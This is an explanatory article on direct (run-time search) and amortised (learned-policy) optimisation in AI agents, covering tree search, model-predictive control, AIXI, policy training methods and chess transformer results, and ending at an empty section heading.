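# Direct and amortised optimisation in AI agents, and what their combination means for alignment

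## The difference between searching for an action and having learned one

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, step after step, towards some goal. Examples include a chess program, a warehouse robot and a language model that edits files on someone's computer. An agent can choose an action by direct optimisation, which means comparing the options open to it when it has to act and taking the one that scores best. It can also use amortised optimisation, in which training fits a function in advance that takes in the situation and returns an action. Each later answer then takes little computation. To amortise a cost is to spread it out, and here the computation used in training is spread over all the answers that follow.

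Most strong agents use both direct and amortised optimisation. The combination interests people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, because the two may fail in different ways.

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving a reward, a number that measures how well it did. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. A value function estimates the total future reward from a situation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Model-free methods learn a policy or a value function straight from experience. Model-based methods also learn to predict what the environment will do next and use those predictions to choose actions or train a policy.

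### Two definitions

Write $s$ for the situation, $a$ for an action and $U(s,a)$ for the score of taking that action there. Direct optimisation computes

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(s,a),$$

the action that makes the score largest. A new situation means a new calculation. Where actions have delayed effects, $U$ can be the total reward that a model predicts, and $a$ can be a whole plan; Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures, is the best-known method of this kind.

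Amortised optimisation starts with a function $f_\phi$ whose parameters $\phi$ are adjustable, in practice the weights of a neural network. Training fits them to a dataset $D$ of situations paired with good answers:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[L(f_\phi(s),\, a)\big],$$

where $L$ measures how far the function's answer lies from the recorded one. From then on the agent simply evaluates $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. The score $U$ plays no part in that evaluation. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, calls such a function fully amortised: once trained, it has no access to the objective at all.

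Training can also work without recorded answers, by adjusting $\phi$ to maximise the average of $U(s, f_\phi(s))$ over the situations in $D$. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms do this, training a network to output whatever action the current value estimate rates highest. The choice between copying answers and maximising the score affects what would happen with unlimited computing power.

Using a learned function can save a lot of computing time. In one of Amos's examples, a small image model needs the solutions to a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems at every training step. Solving them from scratch takes about 8 seconds, while the learned function gives answers of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Over millions of steps, solving from scratch would add months to training.

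Model-based reinforcement learning does not always use direct optimisation to choose actions. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) distinguishes two uses of a model. In decision-time planning, the agent unrolls the model from its current state to pick the next action, which is direct optimisation. In background planning, the agent uses the model to generate simulated experience, which improves its value estimates in advance. An agent that plans this way is model-based, but when it acts it may only evaluate a learned function.

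### Where the distinction came from

The idea is older in statistics than in the study of agents. Bayesian inference estimates which hidden causes best explain observed data, and doing this from scratch for every data point is slow. *Inference Networks*, a documentation page for the probabilistic-modelling library Edward, traces networks that learn to produce these estimates from the Helmholtz machine of 1995 to the variational autoencoder, whose "encoder" network maps each image or text directly to a guess about its hidden causes. The word "amortized" was in use by 2013, when *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman) described doing computation upfront so that a wide range of later queries would be quick.

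Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people save work in the same way. They pointed out that standard inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. They gave 146 participants a puzzle about which officers in a military hierarchy had defected. When an easier question came before a harder one that contained it, a participant's first answer helped to predict the second (a correlation of 0.28). The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had already seen the easier one. The correlation is modest, but the dependence on order is what we would expect if people store and reuse partial answers.

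*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) applied the distinction to reinforcement learning. It uses a known method that treats choosing actions as inferring which actions the agent probably took, given that things turn out optimally. The statisticians' two methods then carry over. Iterative inference adjusts the distribution over actions for the present case. Amortised inference averages the same objective over a dataset and adjusts the parameters of a function that all cases share. The paper also classifies algorithms by whether they produce a plan (a sequence of actions) or a policy. Ordinary model-free learning falls under amortised policies, most planning under iterative plans, and some methods from control theory under iterative policies. The paper placed no methods under amortised plans.

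The same group combined the two methods in a single agent that month. In *Control as Hybrid Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020), a learned policy supplies a first guess and a planner refines it. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) kept the combination and emphasised its efficiency, since such an agent can use extra computation only where necessary.

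Beren Millidge, who co-wrote both July 2020 papers, brought the idea into the alignment debate with a 2022 essay. It used the names "direct" and "amortised" optimisation and argued that the two have different safety properties. Readers welcomed the distinction but found errors in the formulas. The original formulas maximised a divergence and a loss, which should both be minimised, and the amortised formula had one set of parameters on its left-hand side but fitted another. One reader also asked why an essay about choosing actions defined its terms through Bayesian inference, and suggested an argmin over actions instead. The definitions above follow that simpler form, but maximise a score instead of minimising a loss.

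### One choice, two agents

Suppose a delivery agent can reach a depot by three routes, scored by speed. The river road scores 5, the motorway 8 and the hill road 3. One agent has a map and computes all three scores before each trip. Another has a policy fitted to thousands of past trips, and the motorway was the best route on every one. Both agents take the motorway, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching the vans.

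Then a bridge fails and closes the motorway, which never happened in the training data. Driving to the barrier and back lowers that route's score to −2. If the searching agent's map shows the closure, the agent compares 5, −2 and 3 and takes the river road. With yesterday's map, it still computes 8 for the motorway and drives to the barrier. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise states that planning at decision time can let behaviour adapt quickly if the model is accurate.

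The learned policy's response to the closure depends on its input. If the input is only the destination and the hour, it is the same on the morning of the closure as on any other morning, so the policy gives the same output. The van takes the motorway and ends up 7 points worse off than it would on the river road. If the input includes traffic reports, the closure changes the input, and the policy may change its answer too. Whether the new answer is good depends on how the policy behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data.

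Now the motorway is open again, but the delivery firm has changed its objective to saving fuel. Under the new score, the river road gets 4, the motorway 2 and the hill road 6. The searching agent needs only the new $U$ to run the same comparison and take the hill road. *Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the main advantage of planning at decision time, since one can train a model of the world without reward data and later use it to optimise any reward function. The learned policy still takes the motorway, because the old objective exists only as a pattern in $\phi$ and the policy has no input for the new one.

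| | River road | Motorway | Hill road | Searching agent takes | Learned policy takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5 | 8 | 3 | motorway | motorway |
| Motorway closed | 5 | −2 | 3 | river road, if its map shows the closure | motorway, unless its input reveals the closure and it generalises well |
| Fuel replaces speed | 4 | 2 | 6 | hill road | motorway, until someone retrains it |

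*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) explains that a policy network that answers in one pass gets feedback from the objective only during training, after it has produced its estimate, so it cannot adjust when the objective changes. (The paper calls this "direct amortization", which means amortised optimisation, not direct optimisation.) One way round this problem is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes both the situation and a description of the goal as input. For such a policy, a new objective is another kind of new situation, which it can handle to the extent that training covered similar goals.

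### What unlimited computing power would do

Millidge's essay argued that the learned policy's failures do not come from a shortage of computing power. With infinite compute, it claimed, a direct optimiser would find the true optimum, but an amortised optimiser would find only the best possible fit to its training data. If the drivers in the data always took the motorway, more compute would only make the policy imitate that choice more exactly.

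The claim about direct optimisation needs a qualification, because search converges on the optimum of whatever score and model it has. In the route example, a search using an out-of-date map converges on the best route according to that map, which may not be the best route on the current roads.

A reader raised a stronger objection to the claim about amortised optimisation, pointing out that a reinforcement-learning agent would be more likely to use unlimited compute to gather more experience than to fit a fixed dataset ever more closely. An agent that drives indefinitely will eventually meet closed motorways, and a policy fitted to that experience will cover how to respond to them. Unless the agent's exploration method excludes some situations, its data will come to contain the outcomes that a search would have found.

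The objection looks right for agents that generate their own data, and training them on a score strengthens it. A system trained to copy recorded answers can at best copy them perfectly. If it is trained to maximise a score instead, the data supply only the situations, and a flexible enough function, perfectly fitted, would return the best-scoring action in every one. Millidge's contrast therefore holds for imitation of a fixed dataset and weakens as an agent gains the freedom to explore and a score to train on.

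One difference survives the objection, which is that a learned function is limited by the information in its input. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, compared fitting a separate answer for each data point with learning one function for all of them. They proved that the function can reach strictly fewer solutions, however expressive it is, because it must give identical inputs identical outputs, while case-by-case fitting can treat them differently. Whether this does any harm depends on the problem. In models where each hidden variable bears only on its own observation, a learned function can match case-by-case fitting exactly. In one kind of time series, it can do so if it also receives the previous observation. In hidden Markov models, where each hidden state depends on the one before it, the function falls short even with a wider input. Similarly, the policy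 without traffic reports can face two mornings that look the same but have different best routes. No amount of compute will help it tell them apart, but a traffic feed might.

Statisticians call the shortfall the amortisation gap, and some of it depends on the network's design. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) examined networks that summarise $n$ data points by averaging them, and found that the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the summary also retains products of each point's features, the gap shrinks on the order of $1/n^2$. The same networks have another error, part of which does not shrink however many points they receive.

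### Two kinds of calculation, many kinds of agent

In any single calculation, an agent either scores options at run time or it does not, but whole agents are harder to classify. Amos describes semi-amortised models, which start from a learned guess and improve it with some number of steps on the real objective. With no steps, the model is a pure learned policy, while after a great many the initial guess may hardly matter. Anything in between is a mixture, so agents seem to lie on a spectrum rather than in two separate categories.

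Some familiar algorithms don't fit neatly into either category. In Q-learning, a standard model-free method, a learned function scores each available action and the agent takes the one with the highest score. This is technically direct optimisation, because the agent compares options at run time, but the estimates of future reward in those scores were all learned during training. Training is itself a search, over parameters instead of actions. Amos notes that if the dataset shrinks to a single situation, and the function only outputs its own parameters, then fitting it by gradient descent is the same as solving the original problem by gradient descent. A label such as "amortised" therefore makes sense only relative to a particular problem and a particular moment of computation. Even a function labelled amortised might carry out its own search internally, and researchers call such a network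 a mesa-optimiser.

An agent can also come to rely less on planning as it learns. Tschantz and colleagues trained their combined agent on a simple task, steering a point through a small hole in a wall to reach a goal. Early in training, the learned policy's estimates of the best action were so uncertain that planning determined almost every action. By the end, the estimates were precise and planning changed them very little. Tschantz and colleagues compare this to how human behaviour shifts from goal-directed to habitual with experience. For example, a commuter on a familiar road plans very little until there is a detour.

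## How an agent searches for an action at run time

A run-time search needs a set of options, a model that predicts where each option leads, a way to score the results, and a compute budget. In chess, the options are the legal moves and the model is the rules of the game. The score might compare the pieces each side has left, and the clock sets the budget. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) notes that the budget can also be a fixed number of additions to the search tree.

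Exhaustive look-ahead, Monte Carlo tree search and model-predictive control spend the budget in different ways. All of them can run without a trained network.

### Exhaustive look-ahead

The simplest method is to try every option. The program uses its model to generate every position that one move could produce, then every position that could follow each of those, and so on to a fixed depth. These positions form a tree with the current position at its root. The program scores the positions at the bottom, carries the scores back up and plays the first move on the best path.

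In a two-player game, the standard way to account for the opponent's replies is minimax. *Minibal* (2026) explains that a position takes the highest value among its successors when it is the agent's turn, and the lowest when it is the opponent's. Suppose the agent can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 9 and 2 to the agent, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 4 and 5. A good opponent would choose the reply worth 2 after A and the reply worth 4 after B, so the agent plays B, even though only A could lead to the position worth 9.

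These scores usually come from an evaluation function, because the search can rarely reach the end of the game. Chess has about $10^{120}$ possible games, according to *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025). A traditional evaluation function for chess combines features such as material, mobility and king safety. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces the pairing of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same basic design.

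If each position has $b$ possible moves and the search goes $d$ plies deep (a ply is one move by one player), the bottom of the tree has $b^d$ positions. With 30 moves per position, that is 810,000 positions at four plies and 729 million at six. Each extra ply multiplies the work by 30, so a computer twice as fast can search only a fraction of a ply deeper in the same time.

*Research Re* (2024) gives the example of a chess program that evaluates a million positions a second and has two hours for 40 moves, so it can examine 180 million positions per move. With about 35 legal moves in each position, the program can cover all 53 million positions at five plies but only a tenth of the 1.8 billion at six.

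Alpha-beta pruning saves some of this work. In the example above, suppose the program examines B first and finds it is worth 4. It then looks at A and finds the reply worth 2. A cannot be worth more than 2, whatever the other reply leads to, so the program skips that reply. The program chooses the same move as it would under full minimax, and it saves the most work when it examines good moves early.

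### Monte Carlo tree search

Even with pruning, this approach fails in Go. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the average number of available moves at about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Four plies therefore lead to about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go games also last longer, and bad moves are harder to spot.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006, does not try to examine every move. Plaat recalls how much this upset researchers brought up on minimax, who had learned that a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack. MCTS plays out sample games instead. Each simulation has four steps:

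1. Select: start at the current position and follow the tree downwards, choosing moves that have done well or that have had few trials, until some move at the position reached is still untried.
2. Expand: add the position after one untried move to the tree.
3. Simulate: play random moves from there to the end of the game, or to a depth limit.
4. Back up: update the average result and the visit count of every position on the path.

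When the budget runs out, the agent plays the move with the best average result. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) points out that this plain version needs no evaluation function, because each sample game ends with a result.

The most common rule for the selection step is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At position $s$ it picks the move $a$ with the largest value of

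$$\bar{Q}(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is the move's average result so far, $N(s)$ counts the simulations that have passed through the position, and $N(s,a)$ counts those that tried the move. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores.

Take $c = 1$ and a position with 100 simulations, in which one move has won 48 of 80 games and another has won 8 of 20. The first move scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and the second scores 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88, so the next simulation tries the second move despite its lower win rate. If that move then loses twice in a row, its score falls to 0.82 and the search returns to the first.

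On the opponent's turns, the rule picks moves that are good for the opponent. In the earlier example with moves A and B, the first few random games would favour A, because its two outcomes average 5.5 while those of B average 4.5. As the search runs more simulations, a growing share of them go through the reply worth 2, so the average for A falls towards 2 and the search switches to B.

With unlimited simulations, UCT always finds the best move, but in the worst case the time required grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews both results and cites evidence that UCT tends to misjudge "shallow traps", positions in games like chess where the opponent has a short forced win. In Go, MCTS played much better than minimax, but beating the world champions took another ten years and the addition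 of neural networks. The networks' move probabilities guide the selection step through a variant of UCT called pUCT.

### Model-predictive control

Searching a tree of separate moves works poorly for a robot. The simulated humanoid in *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) has 21 controls, each of which can take any value within a range. Even with only three settings per control, the robot would have about 10 billion options at every instant.

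Model-predictive control avoids this branching by optimising a whole sequence of actions at once. To plan $H$ steps ahead from the current state, it looks for

$$(a_1^*, \ldots, a_H^*) = \arg\max_{a_1, \ldots, a_H} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_H + \hat{V}(s_H)\big],$$

the sequence with the highest expected total of the rewards $r_1$ to $r_H$, plus an estimate $\hat{V}$ of the reward still to come from the final state $s_H$. Simple controllers leave out $\hat{V}$. The agent executes the first action, observes the new state and solves the problem again from there.

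*Predictive Sampling* is named after its planner, which is about as simple as such a method can be. The planner makes several random variations of its current plan, simulates them all and keeps the best, then repeats the process from the robot's latest state. Howell and colleagues offered it as a teaching baseline and found it surprisingly competitive with two more elaborate planners. In their software, the humanoid could stand, and could get up again after a push knocked it over. Each planning update in their examples took 1 to 20 milliseconds.

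They argue that refining any one plan is usually a waste of time, because the robot's situation changes before the planner finishes. They describe the task as "more like surfing than mountain climbing".

Replanning also limits the damage from an imperfect model. Suppose each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, given that the previous steps were. A ten-step prediction is then entirely right about 60% of the time, and a fifty-step prediction about 8%. An agent that carries out a fifty-step plan without observing the results will probably go wrong somewhere. If it replans after every step, it starts each plan from a new observation, so earlier prediction errors do not build up.

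However, replanning cannot make up for a badly chosen first action. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent moves up or down twice. Going down first earns 20 whatever the agent does next. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state only "up" earns 30, in the other only "down" does, and the wrong choice earns nothing. Any fixed plan that begins with "up" therefore averages 15, so model-predictive control goes down and earns 20. An agent could earn 30 every time by going up, observing which state it reached, and then choosing its second move. The controller does observe the state before its second move, but it chooses its first move as if it would not. A tree search that branches on the possible outcomes accounts for that later observation when choosing the first move.

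### When search is practical

Chess and Go suit search because their rules provide a perfect model of the game, and simulating a move takes very little time. Both players also see the whole board, there is no randomness, and the game ends with a clear result. Most problems outside games lack at least one of these features.

Chance makes the tree wider, because each action can lead to several states. With 30 actions and ten possible outcomes for each, looking four steps ahead means 8.1 billion paths instead of 810,000. A search can narrow the tree by sampling only a few outcomes for each action, but the number of paths still grows exponentially with depth.

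Hidden information adds to the work at every node. In two-player Texas hold'em poker, a player holding two cards knows only that the opponent has one of 1,225 possible pairs. A search has to evaluate each action against all of these pairs and update their probabilities after each bet. Some planners search over these probability distributions, called belief states, but each node then represents a distribution instead of one known position.

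Long horizons are difficult because they deepen the tree and give the model's errors more time to compound. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) cites both work in which long simulated futures hurt performance and work in which performance kept improving with search depth. It adds that planning at decision time may not be enough when rewards are rare or the task requires long-term strategy. A controller with a fixed horizon ignores anything beyond it unless the designer adds an estimate such as $\hat{V}$.

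The model must also run fast enough to be useful. Howell and colleagues could simulate their humanoid 4,000 times faster than real time on a single processor thread, which left time to compare many plans. They found it hard to imagine simulating cloth or fluids that fast.

### AIXI, the uncomputable ideal

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical description of a searching agent with no limit on its computation. It does not need anyone to supply a model. Instead, it considers every computable environment, meaning every possible world that some computer program could simulate. It discards the programs that conflict with its observations so far and plans with a weighted mixture of the rest. With a horizon at time $m$, its next action is

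$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big(r_t + \cdots + r_m\big) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m}) = o_{1:m} r_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $o$ and $r$ are observations and rewards, and $q$ is a program of $\ell(q)$ bits that would produce them in response to the agent's actions. The alternating maxima and sums describe an exhaustive look-ahead in which AIXI, at each step, takes the best action after averaging over everything that might happen next. The factor $2^{-\ell(q)}$ gives more weight to shorter programs, which are simpler explanations, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

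*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists the core assumptions. The environment must be computable, simpler environments must be more probable in advance, and someone must choose a horizon or a rule for discounting later rewards. The reward comes from outside the agent, along with each observation. Under these assumptions, no other agent earns a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the simpler ones weighted more heavily. Another agent may do better in a particular environment.

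This guarantee depends heavily on the weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", which gives most of the weight to worlds where departing from some arbitrary policy means zero reward for ever. As long as that policy earns a reasonable amount of reward, AIXI follows it and never finds out whether departing from it would really have that result. More computation does not help, just as it does not help the delivery agent with an out-of-date map.

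No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the sum over $q$ exactly. Computable approximations improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. AIXI also cannot reason about itself as part of its environment, because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this by allowing environments that contain other agents of the same kind.

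### Changing the budget or the objective

A searching agent can behave differently when only its search budget changes. In the example with moves A and B, MCTS would probably play A after a handful of simulations and B after thousands. Howell and colleagues saw a similar effect with a simulated four-legged robot, which often struggled to climb a steep slope on slower computers. When they slowed the simulation down to give the planner more time per step, the robot could plan a successful climb with the same model and objective.

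A larger search budget usually improves decisions, but Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which it makes decisions worse. Every position in these games is a win for one side, and a parameter sets how often a wrong move gives the win to the other side. They ran UCT on 500 games for each setting, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. More search led to worse choices under all the settings they tried when every wrong move gave away the win, but the effect almost disappeared when about half did.

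The proposed explanation is that good and bad moves lead to subtrees with nearly the same share of winning positions deep down, so averaging over a large tree blurs the difference between the moves. Between 40% and 50% of the sampled chess positions were unforgiving, meaning that over 90% of the alternatives to the best move were fatal. It is still unknown whether MCTS deteriorates in this way in real games.

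A new objective changes the agent's behaviour at once, as it did when the delivery firm switched from speed to fuel. The software of Howell and colleagues lets the user change a robot's behaviour immediately by moving sliders that set the weights in its cost function. In another of their examples, a simulated hand turns a cube to a target orientation, and the user can change the target while the hand is moving. An agent that relies on an evaluation function or on $\hat{V}$ also needs a new version of it, because the old one still estimates success at the previous objective.

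## How a learned policy replaces search

Training a policy to replace search requires a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. The signal can be a solver's recorded answers, the gradient of a score, or the rewards an agent earns by trial and error.

### Copying a solver's answers

The most direct method is to train the network to copy a slow solver's recorded answers. When the answers are numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints, training usually minimises the average squared distance between the network's answers and the solver's. Behavioural cloning applies the same method to the recorded actions of an expert, human or machine. Training does not require the score $U$, which helps when the score takes a lot of computation or nobody has written it down. But the solver or expert has to solve every training problem first, and Amos notes that this can take too much computation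 when the problems are hard.

Squared distance also ignores the consequences of a mistake. For a robot walking along a ledge, it assigns the same error to a step that lands ten centimetres too far forward, which is harmless, and one that lands ten centimetres to the side, which may end in a fall.

Training a network to minimise squared error causes another problem when a situation has several good answers. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and the solver steers one metre to the left in half of its records and one metre to the right in the other half. If the network steers $f$ metres to the right, its average squared error is $\tfrac12(f-1)^2 + \tfrac12(f+1)^2 = f^2 + 1$. This is smallest at $f = 0$, so the network learns to drive into the obstacle. Networks that output a probability for each option avoid this averaging.

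A copied policy also has to act in situations that its own mistakes create. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes this problem in chess networks that copy the output of a tree search. The training games come from a player that searches, but the network plays without searching and so reaches a different mix of positions. The copied moves may also not suit the network, because a sharp attack can be a mistake for a player that cannot calculate the follow-up.

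### Following the gradient of a score

If a program can compute the score and its gradient, training needs no recorded answers. The network proposes an action, the gradient of $U$ gives the small change to that action that would raise the score fastest, and the chain rule converts this into a change to the weights:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[U(s, f_\phi(s))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f_\phi(s)}{\partial \phi}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_a U(s,a)\Big|_{a=f_\phi(s)}\Big].$$

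This deals with the obstacle because the score is low straight ahead and high on both sides, so as soon as the network's answer leans one way, the gradient pushes it further in that direction. However, the gradient only reflects how the score changes near the current answer. If going left is a long detour, a network that starts out leaning left may never find the better route. Amos describes a common remedy, which is to train a policy that picks actions at random around its best guess. Training then averages the score over a wider area, which smooths out small peaks.

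Reinforcement learning usually trains the policy to maximise a learned value estimate instead of the true score, so the policy also learns to take any actions that the estimate overrates. Amos warns that a policy that scores better on an inaccurate estimate may do worse on the real system.

### Learning from trial and error

An agent can also learn without a solver or a score it can differentiate, as long as it can act and observe the reward. Policy-gradient methods sample an action, then make it more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. On average, the weights move in the direction

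$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $\pi_\phi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$. The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better the action was than expected.

The agent could wait until the end of a game to find out, but then a good move in a lost game would look bad. Temporal-difference learning compares successive value estimates instead:

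$$A(s,a) = r + V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $V$ is the value function. Miłosz and colleagues use a version of this for chess. Suppose the value network gives a player an expected score of 0.55 before a move, and gives the opponent 0.35 after it. The player now expects 0.65, so the advantage is 0.10 and the move becomes more probable. Training also shifts the earlier estimate of 0.55 towards 0.65.

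Because these targets are estimates, errors can reinforce each other. Marino and colleagues describe how a policy learns to favour actions whose value the value network overestimates, and how these inflated values then become the targets for the next round of training. A standard remedy is to train two value networks and use the lower estimate.

Trial and error also depends on exploration. A policy-gradient update gives credit only to actions the policy samples, so once a good action's probability falls close to zero, the agent stops trying it and never learns that it is good. Miłosz and colleagues saw this when they trained a strong chess network by self-play with no safeguard against it. The network's probability of playing out a complete five-move checkmate fell to about 7% of its original value. Adding a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising prevented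 this drop.

### When training pays for itself

Let $C$ be the cost of training, $c_s$ the cost of answering one query by search and $c_p$ the cost of answering it with the policy. After $n$ queries, search has cost $n c_s$ and the learned policy has cost $C + n c_p$. The policy is cheaper once

$$n > \frac{C}{c_s - c_p},$$

the training cost divided by the saving per query. If the training data are $N$ answers from the same solver, collecting them costs $N c_s$, so the policy must answer more than $N$ new queries before it pays for itself.

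Amos measured how much time a learned policy saves in controlling a simulated humanoid. The policy takes in 45 numbers that describe the body's position and motion, and it returns 17 joint torques. A general-purpose optimiser can instead search for the torques that maximise the same learned value estimate. The policy takes 0.65 milliseconds to process a batch of 1,000 states, about 1,000 times faster than the optimiser. In a version that plans three steps ahead with a model, the policy is about 700 times faster.

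The policy saves about 0.65 milliseconds per state. If training it took ten hours, the time saved would equal the training time after about 55 million states. A humanoid that acts 50 times a second would reach that number in about 13 days.

This calculation leaves out delay and the quality of the actions. A robot that must act within 20 milliseconds cannot use a search that takes a second, even if it will only ever need a few actions. Amos's comparison measures both methods by the learned value estimate, and a high estimate does not guarantee that the humanoid moves well.

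Amos finds that learned functions do best on a narrow range of similar problems whose answers vary smoothly. They do worst when a task needs very accurate solutions. If a program can check answers quickly, it can use the learned policy by default and run a slower solver when an answer fails the check.

### The amortisation gap

A learned policy uses one set of weights for every state, so a change that improves its answer in one state can make another answer worse. This is another source of the amortisation gap. In reinforcement learning, let $J_s(\pi)$ be the objective in state $s$, and let $\hat{\pi}_s$ be the best policy for that state alone, chosen from the same family of distributions that the network can output. The gap is then

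$$J_s(\hat{\pi}_s) - J_s(\pi_\phi) \ge 0.$$

Marino and colleagues tried to shrink this gap on a set of simulated robot tasks. An ordinary policy network produces its output in one pass, while theirs takes in its current output and the gradient of the objective, returns an improved output, and repeats this five times before each action. It matched or beat the ordinary network on every task, and it still worked when they replaced the value estimate it had trained on with a different one.

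They then tested whether more optimisation after training would help. Adding 50 gradient steps to each of the ordinary network's answers did not noticeably change its performance. Giving their own network five more rounds raised the estimated objective, but the simulated robots performed about the same, and slightly worse on two tasks.

Part of the explanation is that the gaps were already small. Marino and colleagues also suggest that the extra steps exploited errors in the learned value estimate. But during training, more rounds per action generally improved the final agent. An agent that tries an overrated action in training collects data that can correct the estimate, which doesn't happen at test time. Much of the benefit also seems to have come from exploration, since repeated optimisation could find several good actions in a given state, while the ordinary network settled on one.

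### How much search a chess network can absorb

In chess, a search can test moves against the exact rules of the game, so extra computation helps much more than it did for the simulated robots. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of that search a single network could replace.

The public ChessBench dataset was built from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, evaluated every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion action values, each an estimate of the chance of winning after a particular move. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, were then trained to predict these values. The largest had 270 million parameters.

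To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted value. It compares options at run time, as Q-learning does, without generating a sequence of future moves. Memorisation cannot explain the results, because almost every game soon reaches positions not in the training data.

The table gives the results as Elo ratings, which measure strength by wins and losses. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, and the open-source Leela Chess Zero both combine MCTS with networks trained on their own search results.

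| Player | Search beyond the next move | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | no | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | no | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | no | 1777 | – | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | – | 95.6% |
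| Leela, policy network only | no | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | yes | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer was rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against it. Search with 400 simulations per move also added 693 points to the rating of AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to that of Leela's.

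Ruoss and colleagues caution against reading too much into comparisons between their transformers and other programs. The other programs had access to the history of the game, while the transformers received little more than the current position. The training methods also differed. The researchers consider some conclusions safe only within their own family of networks, where larger models and more data consistently helped. They do not know whether further scaling would close the gap to Stockfish.

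The largest network earned a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, compared with 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

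Resignation matters because the network is bad at finishing games. A forced win in three moves and one in five both count as a 100% chance of winning, and the network has no memory of which plan it was following. It could therefore keep switching between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To prevent this, the program used Stockfish to choose among the top five moves whenever the network rated all of them above 99%, so the games were not entirely free of search.

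The choice of what to copy also mattered. In a comparison of small networks trained on equal amounts of data, those that learned to predict the value of moves or positions played about 250 points stronger than those that learned to predict Stockfish's chosen move. A record of the best move doesn't show how bad the alternatives are. Giving Stockfish ten times longer to label each move made little difference to a small network's puzzle score, which suggests that the network, rather than the quality of the labels, limited the score in that experiment.

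The project's break-even point depends on which engine the network is compared with. Labelling took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, or 766 million seconds. The largest network took 57 milliseconds per move and its teacher took 1,525, a saving of about 1.47 seconds. The network would therefore need to play some 520 million moves to recover the labelling time alone, close to the 530 million positions in the dataset. Leela with 400 simulations took only 116 milliseconds per move and played 559 points better than the network. Against Leela, the network would need about 13 billion moves to break even.

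### Search-free chess in 2026

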